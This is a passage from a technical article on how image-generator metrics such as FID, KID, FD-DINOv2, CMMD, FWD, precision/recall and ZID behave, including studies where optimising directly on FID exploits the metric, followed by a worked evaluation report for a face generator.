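Lee and Kim studied how images change when FID rises on COCO. They used the optimal transport plan behind FID to split the score into contributions from different directions in feature space, which add up to the full FID. In the earlier example with two features, the plan moved points only along the first feature, so the whole FID of 2 came from that direction. With 2,048 features, their method finds the direction with the largest average squared movement, then the largest one perpendicular to it, and so on.

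Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 50 steps had an FID of 14.6 against COCO. The top direction contributed 24.0% of that score, the second 3.8% and the third 2.5%.

These directions are mixtures of Inception features and have no obvious meaning. Lee and Kim named them in three steps:

1. They wrote prompts for the opposite ends of 24 concepts, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene.
2. For each concept, they used CLIP to find the 10% of COCO photographs closest to each end. The difference between the two groups' average Inception features gave a direction for the concept.
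3. They approximated each of the top directions as a combination of a few concept directions.

Simplicity of composition had the largest weight in the top direction, at 0.55, followed by depth of field at 0.12. On average, the generated images had simpler compositions than COCO photographs, with fewer objects and less clutter. The second direction was a mixture of brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor setting. The averages matched along this direction, but the generated images had only 0.56 times the variance of the real ones.

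Lee and Kim then kept the directions fixed and varied the number of steps from 15 to 50. The top direction accounted for 66% of the rise in FID, while the second and third accounted for 3% and 2%. Along the top direction, the gap between the real and generated averages grew from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations. More steps made the pictures even simpler, and therefore less like COCO images.

The leading 440 directions together added 1.62 times the net rise, and the remaining 1,608 offset the excess. In those 1,608 directions, more steps reduced the variance of the generated images by about 1.5%, which brought the images slightly closer to COCO.

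"Simpler composition" is only an approximate name for the top direction. The combination of concepts has a cosine similarity of 0.74 with it, where 1 would be a perfect match. Lee and Kim found that the simplicity concept alone accounted for 39% of the rise in FID, compared with 66% for the top direction. The rest of that direction's contribution has no clear name. When they repeated the analysis at 50 steps with DINOv2 features, simplicity was again the main ingredient of the top direction, but the match was weaker (0.41). That direction contributed 14.0% of the distance.

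They also repeated the step experiment on the same six datasets as Lee and Pak. Extra steps moved the average generated image in a similar direction on every dataset, despite the different captions. This took the images further from COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet but closer to the two face datasets. For MJHQ-30K, the images also moved away along the top direction, but gains in the other directions cancelled the effect on FID.

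FID therefore reflects a real difference on COCO. The generated pictures are less like COCO photographs in at least one respect, and a generator meant to reproduce the clutter of everyday scenes should score worse for it. ImageReward rates each picture separately, so it cannot measure whether the set as a whole has become too simple. A lower FID should not be treated as evidence that the individual pictures are better. This matters for work on faster sampling, where researchers often take an unchanged or lower FID as proof that a shortcut has not harmed quality.

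### How a generator can train on FID

Developers normally use FID to choose between finished models or training settings. Training a generator to lower FID directly is harder, because training uses small batches of images and FID needs tens of thousands. Calculating how 50,000 images change with the generator's weights would take far too much memory and time.

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, solved this by using many images to compute FID but only a few to decide how to change the generator. Their method, FD-loss, starts from a generator that has already finished its ordinary training:

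1. Compute the means and covariances of the real training photographs once. The method does not use the photographs again.
2. Generate 50,000 images and store their Inception features in a queue.
3. Generate a new batch of 1,024 images and compute their features.
4. Combine the new features with the stored ones and compute FID.
5. Calculate the gradient, which shows how small changes in the generator's weights would change FID. This step treats the stored features as constants, so the gradient passes only through the current batch.
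6. Adjust the weights to lower FID, add the new features to the queue, and discard the oldest 1,024. Then return to step 3.

The method's effect on FID depends on the size of the queue. Yang and colleagues tested it on a small version of pMF, a generator that turns noise into an image in a single pass through the network. Before tuning, the generator's FID on ImageNet was 3.31. Tuning with only the current batch raised it to 3.84, while a queue of 50,000 lowered it to 0.89. A queue of 500,000 lowered it less, to 1.22, because many of the stored features came from much earlier versions of the generator.

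A variant without a queue reached a slightly lower FID of 0.81. It keeps running averages of the features and their pairwise products, which are enough to calculate the means and covariances. After each batch, each running average becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the batch's average.

### A lower FID than real photographs

The largest pMF model reached an FID of 0.72, while 50,000 real photographs from ImageNet's validation set had an FID of 1.68. The generator can score lower than real photographs because ImageNet FIDs use the training photographs as the reference set. The tuned generator has learned to reproduce that set's means and covariances, whereas the validation photographs are a separate sample. Much of the generator's 0.72 may be sampling bias, which averaged about 0.6 at this sample size for the ImageNet generators discussed earlier.

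Tuning on FID also shifted the balance from fidelity toward diversity. For the small pMF model, precision fell from 0.81 to 0.76, meaning that a larger share of its images lay far from any real photograph. Recall rose from 0.52 to 0.67, so the images as a set covered more of the variety in real photographs. Both scores ended close to those of the validation photographs, 0.75 and 0.66.

Yang and colleagues also applied FD-loss to the features of other networks, including MAE, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and SigLIP, which was trained to match images with text. The table shows the small pMF model after each kind of tuning. None of the training used CLIP features, so the last column is a separate check.

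| Features used for tuning | FID | Fréchet distance, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.31 | 130.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 118.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 110.2 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 88.7 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 73.9 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 60.8 |
| SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 55.0 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 5.6 |

FID and the CLIP distance rank the models tuned on a single network in exactly opposite orders. The model tuned on SigLIP has the worst FID, more than twice that of the untuned generator, but the best CLIP distance. SigLIP and CLIP were both trained on images paired with text, which may explain part of that model's advantage. It doesn't explain why the models tuned on DINOv2 and MAE, which were trained without text, also have better CLIP distances than the one tuned on Inception-v3.

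Yang and colleagues report that the models tuned on DINOv2, MAE and SigLIP also produce better-looking images than the one tuned on Inception-v3, with better-formed objects. They judged this from sample images and supported it with a ratio that averages Fréchet distances over six networks. They did not ask other people to compare these models' images, so the evidence that the images look better is weaker than the evidence that the feature spaces disagree.

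In a stress test, Yang and colleagues tuned the small pMF model on Inception-based scores, including the Inception Score, with a learning rate 100 times the usual one. The resulting images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, yet FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09 and the Inception Score reached 660, compared with 232 for real photographs. In other early experiments, similar models had FIDs as low as 0.9 despite producing poor images.

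### Noise that matches the moments of photographs

Chen went further and used no generator. Chen's program started with 512 images of random noise, each 64×64 pixels, and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to bring the mean and covariance of the images' Inception features closer to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise at the end.

| 512 images compared with the reference photographs | FID | KID × 1,000,000 |
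|---|---|---|
| Other real photographs | 58.6 | 8.6 |
| Optimised noise | 24.7 | −52 |

The noise is closer to the reference photographs than other photographs are, by both scores. Both KIDs are effectively zero. KID also compares third moments, which the program did not try to match, but any remaining difference was evidently too small to detect. The noise's KID is negative, probably because the unbiased estimator assumes that the two sets are independent, and the program had fitted the noise to the reference set.

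This fitting also biases the comparison of FIDs against the real photographs. With only 512 images, their FID of 58.6 is almost entirely sampling error. The noise avoided much of this error because it was fitted to the chance features of one reference set. Against a second set of photographs, even images that matched the first set's mean and covariance perfectly would have an FID of about 58.6, so the noise would probably lose its advantage. The experiment is good evidence that noise can score about as well as photographs, but not that it would score better on fresh data.

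The same approach worked on CIFAR-10, where the FID was 31.1 for the optimised images and 76.0 for real ones. An ordinary generator is unlikely to produce such images by accident, so they matter mainly when a program has searched for a low score, as FD-loss does.

### Exploiting features that stay fixed

Fitting to a small reference set is less of a concern in an experiment from *AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They froze the small pMF generator and trained a single noise pattern, added to all its images, with the sole aim of lowering FID. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, although the noise was plainly visible. JPEG compression similarly improved the FID of the generated church pictures, but in that case the training photographs contained the same kind of compression traces.

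Gao and colleagues call this kind of exploitation "Fréchet hacking" and found that it also develops during training with FD-loss. They tuned JiT, a diffusion model that normally needs many steps, to make images in one step, with the loss computed only on Inception features. Between training steps 50,000 and 75,000, FID, which is the Fréchet distance on Inception features, fell by 29.4%, while the Fréchet distance on CLIP features rose by 8.5%.

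They attribute the problem to the fixed features. If a network barely responds to some fault, nothing in the training discourages the generator from making it. Adding more fixed networks covers more faults, but the generator can still learn whichever ones all of them miss. AdvFD therefore adds a network that keeps changing, and alternates between two updates:

1. **Generator:** with all the feature networks held fixed, change the generator to reduce the Fréchet distances.
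2. **Extra network:** with the generator held fixed, change the extra network to increase the Fréchet distance between real and generated images in its own features.

The second update trains the extra network to detect differences that the generator has not yet corrected, much like the discriminator in a GAN. However, the network could also increase the distance just by scaling up its features, since doubling every feature makes the distance four times as large. AdvFD prevents this by rescaling the features so that those of the real photographs always have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations. Without the rescaling, FID rose to 10.69.

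The table shows results for the smallest JiT model. All versions were trained on SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE features. The last column averages the distances on features from three networks not used in training (ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP), after dividing each distance by the one for real validation photographs.

| Training | FID | Average ratio on unused networks |
|---|---|---|
| FD-loss | 1.00 | 8.45 |
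| FD-loss for longer, to match AdvFD's computing time | 1.71 | 8.63 |
| FD-loss with an extra network that cannot change | 1.62 | 8.71 |
| AdvFD | 0.79 | 6.03 |

The extra network helped only when it could change, which supports Gao and colleagues' explanation. The result for longer training fits that explanation less well. If the generator were only exploiting the fixed features, its FID should have kept falling, but it rose from 1.00 to 1.71. Unstable training may be part of the problem. The gain from AdvFD was also much smaller for the largest pMF model, where the average ratio fell from 2.69 to 2.50. Gao and colleagues show sample images with cleaner textures and fewer artefacts, but their main evidence is still Fréchet distances, now computed with networks that the training did not use.

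### Why the score still carries information

Despite these failures, FID still seems to have some connection to image quality, because training on it can help. Yang and colleagues describe the small pMF model as visibly better after tuning on Inception features alone, and its distances on the other five networks, which were not used in the tuning, also fell. The next table compares this model with a larger JiT model, which they converted from 50 sampling steps to one with the same method.

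| Features used to measure the distance | Small pMF, change after tuning on FID | Larger JiT, change after conversion using FID |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | −76% | −70% |
| ConvNeXt | −35% | −26% |
| DINOv2 | −26% | +20% |
| MAE | −38% | +89% |
| SigLIP | −16% | +35% |
| CLIP | −10% | −2% |

For pMF, the five other distances also fell, so at least part of the improvement in FID was real, unless all five of the other networks share the same blind spots. But those distances fell by much less than FID, so the size of the drop in FID exaggerates the gain. For JiT, the comparison was harder, because the converted model uses one pass through the network per image and the original used 200. Its FID was still 0.77, compared with 2.59 for the original, which would suggest a large improvement, but three of the five other distances rose.

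FD-loss changes the images themselves, whereas the StyleGAN2 experiment lowered FID by choosing faces with the right top classes, without changing the generator. With a broader set of features, people can see the benefit of FD-loss. Yang and colleagues tested this with models tuned on SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE together. Seventeen people cast 2,929 votes. For each vote, they compared two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. Voters preferred the tuned models to the originals in all three families of generators tested.

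The voters also compared generated images with real validation photographs. The largest pMF model did best of the generators in this test. Voters still preferred the photographs to its images, even though its FID of 0.77 was less than half the photographs' 1.68.

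## Measurements that supply what the two scores leave out

FID and KID rely on the same network, combine realism and variety into a single score, and don't show whether generated images have too much or too little spread. Each of these limitations needs its own measurement. Most proposed replacements begin by changing the network.

### Different features

FD-DINOv2 compares means and covariances with the same formula as FID, but it takes its features from DINOv2, which turns each image into 1,024 numbers. The best evidence for FD-DINOv2 comes from the 41 generators in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. Outside CIFAR-10, no common score based on Inception features correlated strongly with how often people mistook generated images for real ones. The paper concludes that switching to DINOv2 mostly solves this problem. In the earlier count of the nine face generators, however,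 FD-DINOv2 agreed with people on 23 of 36 pairs and FID on 24.

The study also found that FD-DINOv2 puts more weight on fidelity than on diversity. The evidence came from one ImageNet diffusion model run at guidance settings of 1.5 and 4. The images made at 4 fooled people more often but varied less within each class. Their FD-DINOv2 score was worse than at 1.5, but still very good compared with other generators' scores.

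DINOv2 is a much larger network than Inception-v3, so FD-DINOv2 takes longer to compute than FID. *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (Veeramacheneni, Wolter and colleagues, 2023) reports speeds of 53 images per second for FD-DINOv2 and 526 for FID, so 50,000 images take about 16 minutes instead of less than two. DINOv2's training images are also not public, which makes it hard to predict where its features will fail. FD-DINOv2 uses the same formula as FID, so it still misses any difference beyond the mean and covariance.

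CMMD, from Jayasumana and colleagues, changes both the network and the arithmetic. It is the squared MMD between CLIP features, multiplied by 1,000, with a Gaussian kernel in place of KID's cubic one:

*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / (2 × 10²))

CMMD gives two images a similarity of 0.88 if their features are 5 apart and 0.01 if they are 30 apart. Like KID's, its estimate is unbiased. In tests with Stable Diffusion, CMMD was consistent even with small sets of images, while FID needed more than 20,000 images.

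CMMD's developers tested it on a case where FID and KID are both wrong. They compared the text-to-image model Muse with a version that stopped refining images early. Three people judged each of 1,633 pairs of images, and an image won if at least two preferred it.

| | Full Muse | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |
| Share of pairs won | 92.5% | 6.9% |

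The result is clear, but it comes from a single pair of models, and FID was already known to favour every early-stopped version. The raters also judged images made from different prompts from the COCO captions used to compute the scores. The test shows that such contradictions happen, but it doesn't measure how often.

The kernel's width of 10 can also limit CMMD. If most features are much less than 10 apart, the kernel is close to 1 − ‖*x* − *y*‖²/200, and the squared MMD is close to the squared distance between the means divided by 100. CMMD would then barely respond to a change in spread, even though a Gaussian kernel can in principle detect any difference between two distributions.

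### Wavelets instead of a network

The Fréchet Wavelet Distance (FWD) of Veeramacheneni and colleagues uses no trained network, so it cannot inherit a preference for hats or bow ties. Its calculation has four steps:

1. Replace each 2×2 block of pixels with four numbers: an average, a left-right difference, a top-bottom difference and a diagonal difference. This gives four smaller images.
2. Do the same to each of the four, and continue to the fourth level. A 256×256 image becomes 256 "packets" of 16×16 positions, each covering one band of coarse or fine patterns.
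3. Compute the Fréchet distance between the real and generated sets for each packet.
4. Average the 256 distances.

In the striped texture from the first section, with columns of 120 and 136, every block has an average of 128 and a left-right difference of 16. The flat grey that replaced it has the same average but a difference of 0. Shifting the stripes by one pixel reverses the sign of the difference, so the mean over many images may be near zero, but the variance still reflects the texture. Over-smoothed images should therefore have too little variance in the fine packets.

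The table shows results for faces from CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of CelebA, and for small ImageNet pictures.

| Images | Generator | FID | KID | FD-DINOv2 | FWD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | DDGAN | 7.2 | 0.0034 | 200 | 0.41 |
| CelebA-HQ | StyleGAN2 | 15.4 | 0.0155 | 593 | 0.48 |
| CelebA-HQ | DDPM | 19.1 | 0.0152 | 342 | 4.70 |
| CelebA-HQ | StyleSwin | 23.3 | 0.0264 | 255 | 1.53 |
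| CelebA-HQ | DDIM | 32.3 | 0.0313 | 654 | 12.32 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | Improved diffusion, hybrid | 3.1 | 0.0006 | 96 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | BigGAN | 5.1 | 0.0024 | 171 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | EDM | 12.3 | 0.0108 | 114 | 1.16 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | Improved diffusion, VLB | 33.5 | 0.0264 | 671 | 2.18 |

On the faces, FID ranks StyleGAN2 above DDPM, while KID ranks DDPM higher by a margin that could easily be noise. The newer measures don't settle which model is better, because FWD gives the same order as FID and FD-DINOv2 gives the same order as KID.

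On ImageNet, FWD ranks the generators in the same order as FID and KID, and only FD-DINOv2 ranks the diffusion model EDM above BigGAN. Veeramacheneni and colleagues treat the agreement with FID as evidence for FWD, since Inception-v3 was trained on ImageNet. But the 41-generator study found that scores based on Inception features underrate diffusion models on ImageNet too, so FWD may underrate them as well.

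A small user study supports FWD more directly. People mistook 32.5% of DDGAN's faces for real, compared with 20.0% for Projected FastGAN. FWD and FD-DINOv2 also ranked DDGAN higher, but FID ranked Projected FastGAN higher. When the researchers repeated the experiment of selecting StyleGAN2 faces to lower FID, FID improved by about 50% and FD-DINOv2 by about 2%, while FWD stayed the same.

FWD has no representation of faces, so a third eye with realistic texture might raise the distance only slightly. Most of the contrast in photographs is in coarse patterns, which can dominate the average across packets, so the separate packet distances are more useful than the average for finding a loss of fine detail.

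### Dividing by the distance of real photographs

A Fréchet distance of 77 means little by itself, because the scale depends on the network. Yang and colleagues therefore divide it by the distance that real photographs get:

FDr = distance from generated images to training images / distance from validation images to training images

For the largest pMF model before tuning, the DINOv2 distance to ImageNet's training images was 76.96. For the validation photographs it was 14.19, so the ratio is 76.96/14.19 = 5.42. Tuning with FD-loss on three networks lowered the distance to 24.69 and the ratio to 1.74. A ratio of 1 means that the generated images match the training set as well as fresh photographs do. (These are squared distances, so a ratio of 4 corresponds to twice the distance.)

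The full score, FDr⁶, averages the ratios from six networks. These are its parts for the tuned model:

| Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.57 | 1.74 | 0.35 | 2.46 | 5.77 | 1.89 |

The average of 1.89 fits the human votes better than this model's FID does. FDr⁶ also worsened in the stress test on Inception-based scores, rising from 13.70 to 50.66 while FID improved.

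CLIP accounts for half of the total of 1.89, so the score depends heavily on the choice of networks, and the six ratios are worth publishing separately. FDr⁶ also still compares only means and covariances. Yang and colleagues do not see it as a substitute for human judgement.

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Even with a better network, FID and KID combine fidelity and diversity in one number. Precision and recall measure the two separately, but they need a rule for when two images count as close. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues draw a ball around each image in feature space that just reaches its *k*th nearest neighbour in the same set. Precision is the fraction of generated images that lie inside at least one real image's ball, and recall is the fraction of real images that lie inside at least one generated image's ball. They used *k* = 3, 50,000 images per set, and features from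 VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier.

Because the balls around stray generated images can be huge, *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) added two variants that use only the balls around real images. Density is the average number of these balls that a generated image falls in, divided by *k*. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one generated image.

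Here is an example with one feature and *k* = 1. The generated values are −1, 0, 1 and 12.

| Real value | Distance to nearest real neighbour | Ball | Generated values inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 to 2 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 to 4 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 to 6 | none |
| 20 | 16 | 4 to 36 | 12 |

- **Precision:** all four generated values are in some ball, so it is 1.
- **Recall:** the ball around 12 reaches its nearest generated neighbour, 1, and so runs from 1 to 23. It contains 2, 4 and 20, and the ball around 0 contains the real 0, so recall is also 1.
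- **Density:** the generated values lie in 1, 2, 2 and 1 balls, an average of 1.5.
- **Coverage:** three of the four real balls contain a generated value, so it is 0.75.

Precision and recall are perfect even though 12 is at least 8 away from every real value and nothing was generated near 4 or 20. Coverage reflects the gap at 4. With a larger *k*, density also limits the effect of outliers because, as *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) explains, an image that lies only in one outlier's ball adds 1/*k* instead of 1.

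Precision and recall can reveal large differences that don't show up in FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared several versions of StyleGAN on FFHQ. Two had almost the same FID but clearly different precision. One made good faces with limited variety, while nearly all the faces from the other were visibly broken. BigGAN had a good FID for lemons and broccoli despite very low recall, because these classes vary so little that missing much of their variety adds little to FID.

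Fidelity and diversity measures do not always measure what their names suggest. In the 41-generator study, high precision did not consistently go with a high human error rate. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) ran simple checks with known answers, and every fidelity and diversity measure they tested failed many of them. One check places the real and generated points on two spheres of different sizes, so the sets never overlap and every score should be low. In high dimensions, many measures give a low score only when the generated sphere is larger, or only when it is smaller.

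*Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) found that density was strongly biased and noisy with 10,000 samples or fewer. It also found that coverage stayed at 1 while the generated set's variety changed several-fold, because a few well-placed points can lie in many balls. *CADMA* (2026) argues more generally that recall-type measures can give high values to poorly covered distributions.

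Like FID and KID, all four measures fail to detect copies of training photographs. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* also tests three scores designed to detect memorisation, finds none reliable, and recommends searching the training set directly for near-identical images.

### The direction of an error and its significance

Chen designed ZID to test whether a difference between the real and generated sets is larger than chance would produce, and whether the generated images vary too much or too little. FID and KID leave both questions open. *U*ᵣ is the total similarity between images within the real set, and *U*ᵍ is the total within the generated set, which has the same number of images. ZID compares both totals with what they would be if the images were shuffled between the sets.

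If the two sets lie in different places, shuffling mixes unlike images, so *U*ᵣ, *U*ᵍ and their sum are all higher before shuffling than after. If the generated images are merely too alike, *U*ᵍ is still higher before shuffling, but *U*ᵣ is often lower. These changes largely cancel in the sum *U*ᵣ + *U*ᵍ but add up in the difference *U*ᵣ − *U*ᵍ. An unbiased MMD, such as KID, depends only on the sum, which helps explain why KID is so weak at detecting a loss of variety.

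ZID computes the sum and the difference for three kinds of similarity: one based on ranks, and two Gaussian kernels, one wide and one narrow. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Express each of the six results as a number of standard deviations from its shuffled average.
2. Convert each into the probability of a value at least that extreme under a Gaussian, and sort the six from smallest to largest.
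3. Multiply the smallest by 6, the next by 6/2, the next by 6/3 and so on. Take the lowest product, or 1 if all are higher.
4. The ZID score is minus the natural logarithm of that number.

One strong result is enough to produce a high score. If one of the six results is 4 standard deviations out and the rest are near zero, the smallest probability is 0.000063, the lowest product is 0.00038 and the score is 7.9. If all six are 4 standard deviations out, the score is 9.7.

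The permutation test described earlier, applied to the whole ZID score, gives its significance. With 499 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/500, or 0.002. The three differences determine the signed reading, which is negative for too little variety and positive for too much. ZID gives this reading only if the differences are significant and the strong ones agree in sign.

This table adds the neighbour-based measures and ZID to Chen's earlier CIFAR-10 comparison, with 200 images per set. Each value is the share of trials in which the measure detected the change.

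| Change to one set | Density | Recall | Coverage | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move every feature 5% closer to its mean | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| Add a little noise to every feature | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Shift in the direction of greatest variation | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Leave out two of the ten classes | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

FID and KID detected the first two changes in fewer than 10% of trials. Only ZID did reasonably well on all four changes, though KID was better at detecting the shift and FID was better at detecting the missing classes.

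For StyleGAN2-ADA faces, mild truncation raised FID only from 5.97 to 6.97. ZID showed that the change was significant (p = 0.002) and correctly indicated too little variety. Under the strongest truncation, density rose from 0.96 to 1.94 while recall fell from 0.75 to 0.22, so density alone would have suggested a large improvement.

ZID scores grow with the number of images, so they can be compared only at the same sample size, and only with the same features and reference set. With thousands of images, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. ZID sometimes gives no direction, as when the kinds of similarity disagreed for a CIFAR-10 diffusion model at 15 and 25 steps. Most of Chen's tests used Inception features, and with those features ZID detects malformed eyes as poorly as FID does.

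### Colour, contrast and fine detail

The most direct check for over-saturation or over-smoothing is to measure it. Each image's average saturation, contrast and high-band fraction, all introduced earlier, are enough for a start. The program computes them for every real and generated image at full resolution, before any resizing for a network.

A measurement of color saturation should compare the whole distributions, because an average can hide opposite faults. Suppose five photographs have saturations of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, and five generated images have 0.10, 0.12, 0.30, 0.48 and 0.50. Both averages are 0.30. Pairing the sorted values gives gaps of 0.10, 0.13, 0, 0.13 and 0.10, an average of 0.092, because two of the generated images are too dull and two are too vivid.

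These statistics are easy to interpret, but an image can match them without having realistic detail. Random noise raises the high-band fraction without adding pores or hair. JPEG compression also changes the fraction in real photographs. A detailed background can hide smooth skin when the statistics are averaged over the whole image, so it helps to measure cheeks and hair separately.

Human judgment remains the final check on how images look. Evaluators can measure realism by showing people single images and asking whether each one is real. Side-by-side comparison is better for subtle differences, especially if both images share a prompt and random seed, as in the Muse test. Grids of images, like those in the FD-loss study, give some impression of variety, but *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* warns that one bad image can determine how people judge the whole set.

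### A worked report

Suppose a team compares its new face generator with its old one and finds that the new one has a better FID but a worse KID.

| Measurement | Unseen photographs | New generator | Old generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID, 50,000 images | not computed | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Part of FID from the means | not computed | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| KID × 1,000 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| FD-DINOv2, 10,000 images | 60 | 300 | 240 |
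| Precision, DINOv2 features | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Recall, DINOv2 features | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average saturation | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| High-band fraction, relative to photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Share of human votes | not tested | 42% | 58% |

1. **Fix the inputs.** Both generators learn from the same 60,000 FFHQ photographs, which also serve as the reference set, and the other 10,000 stay unseen. The team generates 50,000 images with each generator at its normal settings, saves them as PNGs, and uses one antialiased resizing method and one copy of Inception-v3 for both scores. If the disagreement disappears, the software caused it.
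2. **Measure the uncertainty.** The team repeats both scores with five new batches and extrapolates FID to unlimited images. If FID has a standard deviation of 0.04 between batches, the gap between two generators has one of about 0.06, so a gap of 0.5 is not chance. For KID × 1,000, a standard deviation of 0.05 gives 0.07, against a gap of 0.4. If either gap were within about two standard deviations, there would be no established disagreement to explain. To make claims about the training method, the team would also need several training runs of each generator.
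3. **Split FID.** The covariances contribute 3.3 points for the new generator and 4.2 for the old one. The new generator matches the spread better but has a larger shift in its averages, to which KID responds strongly. This accounts for the disagreement. If the means had matched equally well, correlations or third moments would be the next suspects. ZID, on 5,000 images per set, can show whether the old generator's spread is too small or too large.
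4. **Change the features.** Relative to unseen photographs, the FD-DINOv2 ratios are 300/60 = 5 and 240/60 = 4, which favours the old generator. CMMD provides a second opinion. If both had clearly favoured the new one, accessories and backgrounds might explain its poor KID.
5. **Separate fidelity from diversity.** The new generator has lower precision and higher recall, so it seems to have gained variety at the cost of realism. If it were worse on both, its better FID would deserve suspicion. A search for near-copies of training photographs belongs here too.
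6. **Measure colour and detail at 1,024×1,024.** The new faces are too vivid and have lost more than a quarter of their share of fine detail. Matching values would point to faults of shape instead, such as badly formed eyes or glasses.
7. **Ask people.** Twenty people compare 20 random pairs each, at full size and without knowing which generator made which face. With 400 votes, the standard error is about 2.5 points if the votes are independent, so 58% is a real but modest preference. Votes from one person tend to be alike, so the team should calculate the error from the 20 individual averages. A result near 50% would mean that the measured faults hardly matter to viewers at this size.

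The team could then report that the new generator covers more of the variety in FFHQ, but that its faces are too smooth, its colours are too vivid, and people tend to prefer the old generator's faces. It would publish the settings, sample sizes and standard deviations with the table, and try to correct the colours before training again.
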